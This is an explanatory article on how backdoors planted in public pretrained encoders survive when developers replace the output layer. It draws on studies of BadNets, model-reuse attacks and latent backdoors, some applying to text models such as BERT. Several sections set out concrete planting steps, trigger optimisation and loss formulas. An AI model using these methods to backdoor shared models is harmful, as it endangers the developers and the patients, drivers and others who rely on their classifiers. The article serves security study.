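# Security risks of adapting untrusted public pretrained models by replacing their output layers

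## How a public model is adapted by replacing its output layer

Transfer learning means building a machine-learning model for one task from a model already trained for another. Many classifiers, the programs that sort photographs, sentences or recordings into categories, are built this way. A developer downloads a public pretrained model (the teacher), replaces its output layer with a new one, and trains the result (the student) on a small dataset for the new task. Training a strong image model from scratch takes a million or more pictures and a great deal of computing, whereas adapting one may take a few hundred pictures and an afternoon.

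The adapted model (the student) keeps all of the public model (the teacher) except its output layer. The developer usually knows little about the people who made the teacher, and one of them may have planted a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a student that reads road signs could classify every ordinary sign correctly but report a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed limit.

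### Encoder and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an input x, such as an image, into a fixed-length list of numbers called the feature vector, v = f(x). The head turns that vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, write the classifier as a composite function, y = g(f(x)), where f is the encoder and g is the head.

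The numbers in a feature vector get their meaning from the teacher's training rather than from anyone's choice. That training pushes inputs of the same class towards similar vectors and inputs of different classes apart. Because the encoder already groups inputs this way, the head can be very simple. It is usually a single layer that computes Wv + b, where the matrix W has one row of weights for each class and b has one number, called a bias, for each class.

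For example, ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, has about 25.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its encoder produces 2,048 features, and the standard version sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The head therefore has 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, or 2,049,000 parameters. A skin clinic that wants to sort photographs of lesions into five kinds needs a new head with 2,048 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 10,245 parameters. The clinic discards about 8% of the parameters it downloaded and keeps the other 23.5 million or so. The new head makes up about 0.04% of the finished student, and the rest came from the download.

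### From download to deployment

The developer first chooses a teacher whose original task resembles the new one and whose size suits the available hardware. Developers often have little information on which to base this choice. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated standardised documentation records for 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site from which anyone can download model files). The part of the record covering topics such as training data, evaluation and limitations had an average completeness score of 19.5%, and only 38,542 records named a dataset.

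The developer next downloads the model's weights, a configuration file that describes the layers and, for text models, a tokeniser that splits text into pieces. The download sometimes also includes program code, and certain weight files can run code when loaded. One function call usually fetches everything, and unless the developer specifies a version, it fetches whatever the repository holds that day. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, examined 401 open-source projects that build on pretrained models and found that only 12% specified a version.

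*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how a developer replaces the head of a pretrained teacher model with N layers. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers and adds a new last layer with one output for each class in the new task. The developer then freezes the weights of the first K layers and trains the other N − K. Continuing to train the teacher's own layers on the new data is called fine-tuning. The publisher who supplies the teacher's weights usually also suggests a value for K in the instructions, and the paper cites tutorials by Google and Facebook that recommended training only the last layer.

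The new head starts with random weights, so its first predictions are arbitrary. The developer then trains the student on labelled examples (x, y), adjusting the unfrozen parameters to reduce a loss, ℓ(g(f(x)), y), that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. If the whole encoder f is frozen, only the head g can change, and the developer can save time by computing each example's feature vector once and storing it.

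Before deployment, the developer measures the student's accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. If the accuracy is high enough, the developer deploys the student, and its teacher is likely to remain in use for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) followed 323 GitHub projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their pretrained models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. Most of those changes added a model and left the old ones in place.

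### How much of the teacher to train

Training only the head takes the least computation. The clinic would adjust 10,245 parameters, which a laptop can do in minutes once it has the feature vectors. Training so few parameters also reduces the risk of overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Practitioners choose this method for small datasets and for tasks similar to the teacher's. However, the head can only use the features the encoder extracts. An encoder trained to tell dogs from lorries may discard the fine texture that distinguishes one lesion from another, which no head can recover.

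When accuracy stalls for that reason, the usual remedy is to unfreeze the last few layers as well. Early layers of an image network respond to edges and colours, which are useful for almost any image task, while later layers respond to combinations more specific to the teacher's task. The last few layers can still contain most of the network's parameters. For example, the last of ResNet-50's four stages holds about 15 million parameters, nearly two thirds of the clinic's student.

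Fine-tuning the whole network makes sense when the developer has at least thousands of examples, or when the new inputs differ greatly from the pretraining data, as X-rays differ from everyday photographs. It takes more computation and care than training only the new output layer. Developers typically update the weights in small steps so that early errors from the randomly initialized output layer do not ruin the pretrained encoder.

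Layers can change during training even when their weights are frozen. ResNet-50 contains normalisation layers that keep running averages of the values passing through them. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, these averages keep updating during training unless the developer turns that off separately. A student with frozen layers may therefore compute slightly different features from its teacher.

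Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise introduced for large language models. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number called the rank. Training adjusts only A and B. For a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, a rank of 8 leaves 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 numbers to train, about 2%. B starts at zero, so the student's encoder initially behaves exactly like the teacher's. A developer building a classifier trains the new head in full alongside these matrices.

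People choose LoRA mainly to save memory. Training stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, so adjusting all the parameters of a model with billions of them can require more memory than the available hardware has. LoRA also lets one stored copy of a teacher serve many tasks, each with its own small add-on and head.

### Text encoders and language models

The same step works on text. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in missing words, and its original head scores every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for each gap. A developer who wants to sort customer messages by intent replaces that head with one that has an output for each intent. The base version of BERT produces 768 features for a sentence, so a two-class head needs only 1,538 parameters, while the encoder has more than 100 million. Yasmin and colleagues list intent recognition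 with BERT among their examples of adaptation, along with a variant that has a single numerical output instead of classes.

Developers can also turn a language model that generates text into a classifier by replacing its output layer, which scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 4,096 features per token and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that layer has about 524 million weights, while a five-class head without biases has 20,480. The new head normally takes the features of the last token in the text as input. In these models, each token's features depend only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's features can reflect the whole text. Developers build reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, in much the same way, but with a single output.

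One kind of classifier needs no trained head. OpenAI's CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and the vectors they produce can be compared directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains how a developer can write a sentence such as "A photo of a stop sign" for each class, encode the sentences, and assign an image to the class whose sentence vector is closest to the image's vector. The sentence vectors take the place of the rows of W. The developer supplies no labelled data, and the decision depends entirely on downloaded weights.

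### How common the practice is

In an early count, Ji and colleagues found that of 16,167 machine-learning repositories active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five well-known families of pretrained image network. VGG was the most common, used in 931 repositories, while ResNet was used in 341.

The supply of public models has since grown, and Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 3,192,960 of them. Erfan and colleagues counted 100,576 repositories created there in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025, with text classification among the largest task groups. Downloads are concentrated in a small share of these repositories. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported from Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those below a billion parameters, which include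 ResNet-50, BERT and most other classic teacher models, account for 83% of all downloads to date.

Code is better evidence than download counts of how people use pretrained models. Yasmin and colleagues drew their 401 projects from a collection of 28,575 repositories that reuse such models. Adapting a model was far more common than running it unchanged. In 59% of the pipelines, the model served mainly to extract features, and in another 21% it made predictions such as class labels. Projects that extract features need the encoder, but not all of them add a new head, since some feed the features to a search engine or a clustering program.

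Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Parent and child had different tasks in 23% of the links they examined. The changes were mostly from general tasks, such as feature extraction and filling in words, to classification, which usually requires a new head. The 23% is only a rough guide to how often developers replace heads, because a developer who switches to a different set of image classes also replaces the head, but the recorded task stays the same.

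Weighting models by downloads gives a similar picture, though the share of text encoders has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) annotated 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand. Supervised fine-tuning was the most common way of deriving one model from another, at 21% of downloads. Text encoders made up 32.8% of downloads in 2025, down from 76.8% in the years up to 2022. Convolutional networks, which include ResNet, made up another 8.8% in 2025. Generative models have therefore displaced much of this traffic, but not all of it.

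None of these studies counts head replacements specifically, and they rely on incomplete records. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, a 2026 paper on missing model metadata, could assign a broad task to only 49.2% of the Hugging Face models it collected, because the rest had no task label.

Much of this reuse also starts from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 90.1% of them derived from just 161 base models. Of the base models in that dataset, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from other models, and the longest chain ran to 40 generations. A developer's teacher model may therefore already have been adapted from another model and contain changes made by several strangers.

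### Who the attacker may be

In this setting, the developer is honest and nobody has tampered with the new dataset or output layer. The attacker compromises the teacher model before the developer adapts it. In BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers: a provider who trains an encoder and plants a backdoor in it before release, and a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. An employee with access to a reputable provider's training process could also plant a backdoor, and the encoder would then be released under a trusted name. A data poisoner has the least control, because they never touch the weights and can only plant examples where the teacher's makers will collect them. Jia and colleagues note that their attack does not affect a developer who gets an unaltered encoder from a trustworthy provider.

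An altered teacher model can also enter a system as an update after deployment. Ji and colleagues point out that publishers release new versions as more data becomes available, and that developers are tempted to install them in a running system without close inspection.

Anyone who controls the weights can change any of them, choose the trigger, and write the instructions that come with the model. What they lack is sight of the student. They do not have its training data and cannot interfere with its training, and they may not even know how many classes it will have. They make up for this with surrogate data, which they collect to stand in for the victim's. How much they need, and how much they must guess about the developer's habits, differs from one attack to the next:

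| Work | What the attacker collects | What the attacker assumes about the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Examples of the class to attack, and other examples from a similar task | The developer freezes the recommended layers |
| Ji and colleagues | The input to be misclassified, and one example of the desired class | Nothing about the head or the choice of frozen layers |
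| Jia and colleagues | Unlabelled images, and one or more examples of each class to attack | The developer uses the encoder to extract features |

The attacker also needs a way to get an input to the student once it is in service. For most backdoors, that input must contain an added trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of printed glasses. Ji and colleagues instead use "trigger" to mean one particular input, such as a photograph of the attacker's own face. In their attack, the altered teacher makes the student mistake that face for someone else's without any added pattern.

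### Two measurements, and what validation misses

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the student classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it puts in the target class, the class the attacker has chosen:

- clean accuracy = share of test inputs x for which g(f(x)) is the true class
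- attack success rate = share of triggered inputs x′ for which g(f(x′)) is the target class

The second figure should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, an accurate student with no backdoor would score about 20% on a balanced five-class test. A fair experiment also measures this rate on a student built from a clean teacher, since a large enough sticker can make any model misclassify an input.

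An attacker wants both numbers to be high. Jia and colleagues call these the effectiveness goal and the utility goal. The utility goal helps conceal the attack, because users would soon abandon a teacher that produced poor students. Ji and colleagues compared speech-recognition systems built on clean and altered teachers and found that accuracy on untargeted inputs differed by less than 0.2%. Two training runs without tampering can differ by that much because the head's starting weights are random.

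Validation does not reveal the backdoor because it estimates the student's accuracy on inputs like those in the validation set, and the attacker has picked a trigger that such inputs practically never contain. A clean student and a backdoored one can agree on every validation example and still give different outputs on every triggered one. Collecting more clean data makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise but does not measure accuracy on triggered inputs. The developer also cannot try triggers until one works, because there are too many. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in full colour has 1,200 values with 256 settings each, which allows roughly 10^2,890 different patches, even before counting their possible positions on the image.

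Testing the teacher before adapting it may not reveal a backdoor either. Yao and colleagues designed their backdoor around a class that the teacher does not have, such as a person whom a face-recognition model was not trained to identify. The backdoor causes no wrong answers for a test to detect until a developer adds that person to the student's classes.

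## Why a backdoor survives the replacement

Replacing the head deletes every weight that connected the teacher's features to the teacher's classes, and some backdoors disappear with those weights. But a backdoor can survive if it lies in how the encoder turns triggered inputs into features, because the developer keeps the encoder and trains the new head on its output.

### Feature collisions

The head receives only the feature vector, not the image. Suppose an attacker alters an encoder so that a speed-limit sign with a yellow sticker produces exactly the same feature vector as a genuine stop sign. Any head then gives the two signs identical scores, so a head that classifies the genuine stop sign correctly also classifies the stickered speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The attacker needs no access to the student's training, because the developer trains the head on clean data to map those features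 to the label "stop".

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for a student model whose first K layers are frozen. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so if the triggered input matches the target at layer K, no later layer can separate the two, however long the developer trains. If they match only above layer K, training may still separate them, because it can change the layers that produce the match.

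Researchers call this kind of overlap a feature collision, a term familiar from data poisoning. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a poisoning attack in which the attacker slightly alters training images of one class until their features lie close to those of a chosen test image. A classifier trained on them tends to assign that whole neighbourhood, including the test image, to the wrong class. The attacker tampers with the student's data and leaves the encoder clean, which is the reverse of what happens with a compromised teacher.

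Exact feature matches are hard to produce for every triggered input, and Jia and colleagues claim only that a student built on similar features will "likely" predict the target class. We can calculate how similar the features must be for a linear head.

### How close is close enough

Let u be the feature vector of a genuine input from the target class t, and let v be the feature vector of a triggered input. A linear head gives class c the score w꜀·v + b꜀, where w꜀ is that class's row of weights and b꜀ its bias. On the genuine input, class t beats another class j by the gap

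mⱼ(u) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·u + (bₜ − bⱼ).

The same formula with v in place of u gives the gap on the triggered input. Subtracting one from the other cancels the biases:

mⱼ(v) − mⱼ(u) = (wₜ − wⱼ)·(v − u).

The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the gap changes by at most ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ × ‖v − u‖. The student therefore puts the triggered input in class t whenever, for every other class j,

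‖v − u‖ < mⱼ(u) / ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from the genuine input's features to the boundary between classes t and j. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a more general version for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with its input, and shows that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. The paper's aim was to guarantee that a small change to an image could not alter its label. When the input is a feature vector, the same inequality guarantees that the attacker's input gets the same label as the genuine one.

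In a two-feature example, the original head's score for "stop" is the first feature, and its score for "speed limit" is the second. The developer replaces this head with one that has equal biases and whose "stop" weights minus its "speed limit" weights equal (2, −1). The student reports a stop sign when its "stop" score is higher than its "speed limit" score.

| Input | Features | Gap with the original head | Gap with the new head |
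|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine stop sign | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (0, 4) | −4 | −4 |
| Speed-limit sign with the trigger | (3.8, 0.2) | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Both heads classify the ordinary signs correctly but misclassify the triggered sign as a stop sign. The triggered sign's features lie about 0.28 from those of the genuine stop sign, while the new head's boundary is 8/√5, or about 3.6, away. The gap changes by 0.6, within the bound of 0.63. The developer would need a head whose boundary passes between (4, 0) and (3.8, 0.2) to classify the triggered sign correctly, and nothing in the clean training data would move the boundary there.

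Multiplying all the head's weights and biases by the same number does not help, since it enlarges the gap and the weight difference equally. Training the head better may even help the attacker. The usual loss falls as the gap on genuine stop signs grows, so a well-trained head tends to put the boundary further from them. A triggered input near them is then more likely to fall on the same side and be classified as a stop sign.

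The inequality is sufficient but not necessary. A triggered input can be far from u and still be classified as t if the difference is in features that don't affect the head's output or that favour t. For a head with several layers, the maximum rate at which the gap can change near u replaces ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖. That rate can be much larger, and the guarantee then covers a smaller distance.

### Where the argument breaks down

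The argument assumes that the encoder does not change. Fine-tuning changes both u and v, and they can diverge because the clean data contain no triggered inputs to keep them close. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes fine-tuning a German traffic-sign model on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor planted through poisoned training data faded slowly, while one made by editing the weights directly disappeared after one pass through the data.

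The student must also have the target class. A model that only distinguishes speed limits has no "stop" output, so it would give a triggered sign whatever label it gives a stop sign. That label may well be wrong, but the attacker did not choose it. Similarly, if the student has a "stop" class but misclassifies the particular stop sign whose features the attacker copied, it tends to misclassify the triggered sign the same way. The attack therefore works best on students that recognise the target class well.

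Many backdoors do not create a collision. An attacker who poisons a teacher's labelled data needs only the teacher's final scores to be wrong. The teacher can produce those scores by learning a separate feature that detects the sticker and a large weight in its head that connects this feature to "stop". Suppose the example above had a third feature, with an ordinary speed-limit sign at (0, 4, 0) and a stickered one at (0, 4, 6). If the teacher's head adds the third feature to the score for "stop", the stickered sign scores 6 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit".

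The developer then discards that head and trains a new linear one on clean data, where the third feature, which detects the sticker, is always zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't adjust the new weights on that feature, and they stay close to their random starting values. The encoder still detects the sticker, but its effect on the student's scores now depends on those random values. Yao and colleagues note that earlier methods tie the trigger to the final layer, which transfer learning replaces, while their own attack ties it to frozen features.

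*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023), a paper on networks that several parties train in separate pieces, directly tested this weakness. It started with a handwritten-digit classifier whose backdoor worked every time, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on clean data. On the same digits, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 57.41%. It was 0.25% on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and 3.2% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The drop on the original digits is more telling than the low rate on clothing, because the digit task had not changed, whereas no item of clothing corresponds to a digit.

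### BadNets

In the earliest well-known demonstration that a backdoor can affect an adapted model, the backdoor again survived only in part. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find and classify US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images and three broad classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They added copies of the training images with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note and gave those copies false labels. In one version the false label was always "speed limit", and the network misread more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

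In another version, each triggered sign got a randomly chosen wrong label, and the network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

They then acted as a developer who downloads the US model to classify Swedish signs into five categories. The developer keeps the convolutional layers and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they adapted a US model trained without the backdoor in the same way. They also tried to strengthen the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k before the developer downloaded the model.

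| Teacher | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without amplification, the student built on the backdoored teacher was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the honest student, so validation would have raised no suspicion. The trigger reduced its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the honest student. The comparison with the honest student matters most for warning signs, where the trigger reduced the backdoored student's accuracy by 22.6 points but also reduced the honest student's by 17.3.

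Amplifying the trigger neurons by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest student's figure. The paper's text reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but in its table clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower than the honest student's and 6.6 points lower than the student's without amplification. A developer who expected about 73% might notice the drop, although most developers have no honest copy of the same teacher for comparison.

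These results show that the backdoor reduces accuracy, but not that an attacker can make the student model assign a Swedish sign to a chosen class. Gu and colleagues counted the transfer attack as a success if the student did well on clean signs and badly on triggered ones, and reported no attack success rate for a target class. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), describes the effect as a partial loss of accuracy and notes that the attack was not specifically designed for transfer learning.

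The sticker-feature example suggests why. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the trigger neurons still fired in the Swedish student, but the new fully connected layers had trained on clean signs, which barely activated those neurons. Their signal would then disturb the scores without favouring any class the attacker had picked, and amplifying the neurons would increase the disturbance. This is an inference, since Gu and colleagues did not record which wrong classes the student predicted. The falling clean accuracy also suggests that the trigger neurons fired at least slightly on clean signs.

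The paper also surveyed the security of a public model repository to judge how easily an attacker could deliver such a teacher to a developer.

### Model-reuse attacks

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to move the triggered input's features towards those of the desired class. Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) did this for single inputs in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*. They altered the encoder of a skin-cancer classifier so that the student would classify one chosen patient's malignant lesion as benign. At their best settings, the attack succeeded almost every time, even after the developer had fine-tuned the whole network. However, the attacker had half of the student's training data by default.

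They also attacked a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from a sequence of medical events, which it treats like the words of a sentence. Its encoder was a table with one vector for each of 2,761 events, and changing 20 of them was usually enough. With 1,000 patient records, the attack succeeded on 85–94% of targeted patients, depending on the disease, when the head was a simple linear classifier (logistic regression), and on 73–85% when it was a small neural network. The difference is consistent with the collision argument, whose guarantee is strongest for linear heads.

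Ji and colleagues developed this approach into the model-reuse attack, which needs none of the student's training data. Let x₋ be the input that the student should misread and x₊ the reference input, the attacker's one example of the desired class. The attacker alters a genuine encoder f in three steps:

1. The attacker makes noisy copies of x₋ and x₊. An optimisation first finds which parts of each input matter most to the teacher's original classification, and the noise goes mainly into the other parts.
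2. The attacker finds the features that stay large and stable across the copies. The score for feature i is sᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ, its mean divided by its standard deviation, and the features with the largest absolute scores count as salient.
3. The attacker adjusts a few parameters in one layer of the encoder, so that x₋ looks more like x₊ in the salient features of both inputs.

For the third step, the attacker calculates how much a change in each parameter p would help:

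φ⁺(p) = Σ sᵢ(x₊) ∂fᵢ(x₋)/∂p − Σ sᵢ(x₋) ∂fᵢ(x₋)/∂p.

The first sum runs over the salient features of x₊ and the second over those of x₋. A parameter with a large φ⁺ can strengthen the features that mark x₊ and weaken those that mark x₋. A second quantity, φ⁻, measures how much the parameter affects x₊ itself and roughly indicates its effect on all other inputs. The attacker changes only parameters for which φ⁺ is large in absolute value and φ⁻ is small, then recalculates everything and repeats until the features of x₋ stabilize. At the usual setting, each round can change at most 5% of the chosen layer's parameters.

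The resulting collision is partial because the attack aligns only the features that seem to determine the classification. This can be enough, since differences in features the head does not use do not change its output. In the speech model, different inputs also tended to have different salient features, which may help explain how an attacker can change the model's features for one input without affecting many others.

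Ji and colleagues tested the attack on four applications. In the three classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the student put one chosen input in one chosen class, with a newly altered encoder for each trial. The developer fine-tuned the whole network every time:

| Student | Teacher's original task | Clean accuracy with a genuine teacher | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
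|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion screening, 3 classes | ImageNet objects | 77.2% | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Spoken digits, 10 classes | Spoken digits from another dataset | 82.2% | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Face verification, 500 people | Faces of 2,622 other identities | 90.2% | 97% | 0.3 points |

The fourth application predicted a car's steering angle from three cameras, each with its own encoder. Its output is a number, so the attack had no target class. With genuine encoders, the mean squared error was 0.018. When the attacker altered one of the three encoders, the squared error on the targeted scenes rose to 0.22. It reached 0.67 when all three cameras used altered encoders that the attacker had crafted jointly.

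The collision argument alone would not predict results this strong, because full fine-tuning can move the features apart. In the skin-lesion case, the attack still succeeded around 96% of the time once training had settled, after about 400 passes through the data. In the speech model, the attack worked best when it changed an intermediate layer of the encoder. Fine-tuning easily undid changes in the last layer, while changes in early layers had to be so large that they reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

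Ji and colleagues report results for head-only training only for speech. The attack succeeded in every trial, as expected when training leaves the encoder unchanged, but the student's accuracy was about 12 points lower than with full fine-tuning. They concluded that training only the head might not be practical, and used full fine-tuning in the remaining experiments. That conclusion may not hold for other tasks, since freezing the encoder reduces accuracy only slightly when its features already suit the new data.

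The attack also worked with heads that the attacker had not anticipated. When a fully connected, residual or convolutional layer was added to the skin-lesion head, the attack's success rate was between 80% and 99%, and 73% of the altered encoders worked with every alternative. Ji and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that most heads are simple enough to behave almost linearly, so a shift in the features produces a roughly proportional shift in the scores. A more complicated head might resist the attack better, but it would be harder to train on the small datasets that lead people to use a public teacher.

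One altered encoder can also target several inputs. With ten chosen skin lesions, the students misread all ten in 90% of trials, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. But the attacker must choose the inputs in advance. The students also misread nearly all noisy copies of those inputs, but the experiments did not test new photographs of the same lesion or face under different lighting. They also took both the chosen input and the reference from the victim's dataset, whereas a real attacker would probably have to find a reference elsewhere.

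## Backdoors aimed at a class the attacker expects the student to have

The model-reuse attack works only on inputs the attacker picked in advance. An attacker who correctly predicts one of the student's classes can create a trigger that works on any input, such as a sticker that makes the student classify any speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The attacker alters the encoder so that it gives triggered inputs nearly the same features as pictures of the predicted class. Yao and colleagues did this in 2019 with teachers trained on labelled data, and Jia and colleagues did it in 2021 with encoders trained without labels.

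### Planting a latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues call their backdoor latent because it stays dormant until a developer adds the target class. In their example, an attacker alters a public face-recognition model whose classes do not include Elon Musk, so that it computes Musk's features for anyone with a certain tattoo. If Tesla later adapts that model to recognise its own people, including Musk, the student model will identify anyone with the tattoo as Musk.

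The attacker starts with a clean teacher and two sets of images. The target set shows the target class, and the non-target set shows other classes from a similar task. For a student that will identify people by their irises, the non-target set would be the irises of other people. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gives the teacher a new head that covers the target and non-target classes, then retrains the model on both sets. This matters most when the teacher's original task is very different from the student's.
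2. The attacker fixes the trigger's shape and position and calculates the pixel values that bring triggered images closest to the target class at a chosen inner layer.
3. The attacker adjusts the model's weights to bring them closer still.
4. The attacker puts the original head back, so that the model lists only its original classes.
5. The attacker releases the teacher with advice to freeze every layer up to the chosen one, and possibly some later ones.

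In symbols, a triggered image is

A(x) = (1 − m)∘x + m∘Δ.

The mask m is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, Δ contains the trigger's pixel values, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. Let h(x) be the output of the chosen layer. Step 2 leaves the weights alone and looks for the Δ that minimises

Σ D(h(A(x)), h(xₜ)),

where the sum pairs every collected image x with every target image xₜ. D measures how much two sets of features differ, and Yao and colleagues use the mean squared error.

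Step 3 keeps Δ fixed and changes the weights. It represents the target class by a single feature vector φ, the one with the smallest total difference from the target images' features. With squared error, φ is their average. For each image x with label y, the attacker reduces

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(h(A(x)), φ),

where F(x) is the output of the whole retrained model. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second pulls the features of triggered images towards φ, and λ sets the balance between the two.

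Calculating the trigger in step 2 was essential. On road signs, Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns instead, and all had success rates below 20%. The calculated trigger already produces features near the target, which makes it easier to find suitable weights in step 3.

The attacker prefers an early layer because developers are more likely to leave early layers frozen. But early convolutional layers can output many numbers (about 25,000 in the face model), which often made the optimisation in step 3 fail. The earliest layer that worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. The attack therefore depends on the developer following the advice about freezing, and it failed completely when the developer also trained a layer before the chosen one.

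### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, using a square trigger that covered 4% of the image in the bottom right corner. They ran each test with several target images and again with only one:

| Student's task | Teacher's task | Target images | Attack success rate | Success rate with one target image | Clean accuracy (several target images) | Clean accuracy with a clean teacher |
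|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5–9 | Digits 0–4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 17 US road signs | German road signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of 65 people | Faces of about 2,600 others | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises of 520 people | Faces | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The triggered images came from the attacker's sources. For example, the student model for US signs was given German signs with the trigger. The attack succeeded at the same rate when the trigger was added to the student's own test images.

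Yao and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable to that of students with a clean teacher. This is true of three tasks, but on face recognition accuracy fell by 5.6 points and the error rate roughly tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. The loss was 3.4 points when the attacker planted the backdoor one layer later. The loss may be partly because the attacker retrained the face model on only about 3,000 images of 31 people, whereas its original training used 2.6 million images. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

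They also did not report how well the teacher performed its original task after step 4. The restored head was trained on features from the original encoder, which steps 1 and 3 change. The released model has the right output classes, but a developer who tested it on celebrity faces might find it less accurate than advertised.

With one target image, φ is that image's features, which may be far from those of a typical member of the class. The success rate fell most for digits, where the teacher had only four layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more freedom to adjust their features. The 46.6% for digits also overstates the backdoor's effect. The triggered images were digits from 0 to 4, which the student had to place in one of five wrong classes, so about 20% might land in the target class without any backdoor. The tables do not give the trigger's success rate on students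 with a clean teacher.

The attack needs little non-target data. For faces, images of eight other people were enough for a 100% success rate, and images of two gave 83.6%. When the attacker had images of all 31 people, four per person gave 100% and two per person gave 93.1%.

### Target images from other sources

In those tests, the attacker's target images came from the same dataset as the student's training images. A real attacker would probably have to find images elsewhere, so Yao and colleagues ran three more tests with photographs from other sources.

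For road signs, the researchers photographed stop signs on US streets with smartphones (the paper gives the number of photographs as both 10 and 16). The student model, trained on a standard US dataset, classified every triggered image as "stop". With one photograph, the attack's success rate was 67.1%.

For irises, they cropped the eyes from five headshots of the target found through Google. The student was trained on 160 smartphone photographs of eight volunteers' irises. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with all five images and 77.1% with one.

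In the third test's scenario, an attacker plants backdoors for several presidential candidates and waits for the White House to add the winner to its face-recognition system. Yao and colleagues collected ten low-resolution headshots of each of nine political leaders, and trained a student to recognise 13 people from frames of YouTube videos. A backdoor for one leader succeeded 99.8% of the time, or 90.0% with a single headshot. The success rate stayed near 100% with backdoors for up to three leaders in the same teacher, and fell to 60% with all nine. An attacker who is unsure which class the student will have can therefore plant several backdoors, though planting many makes them less reliable.

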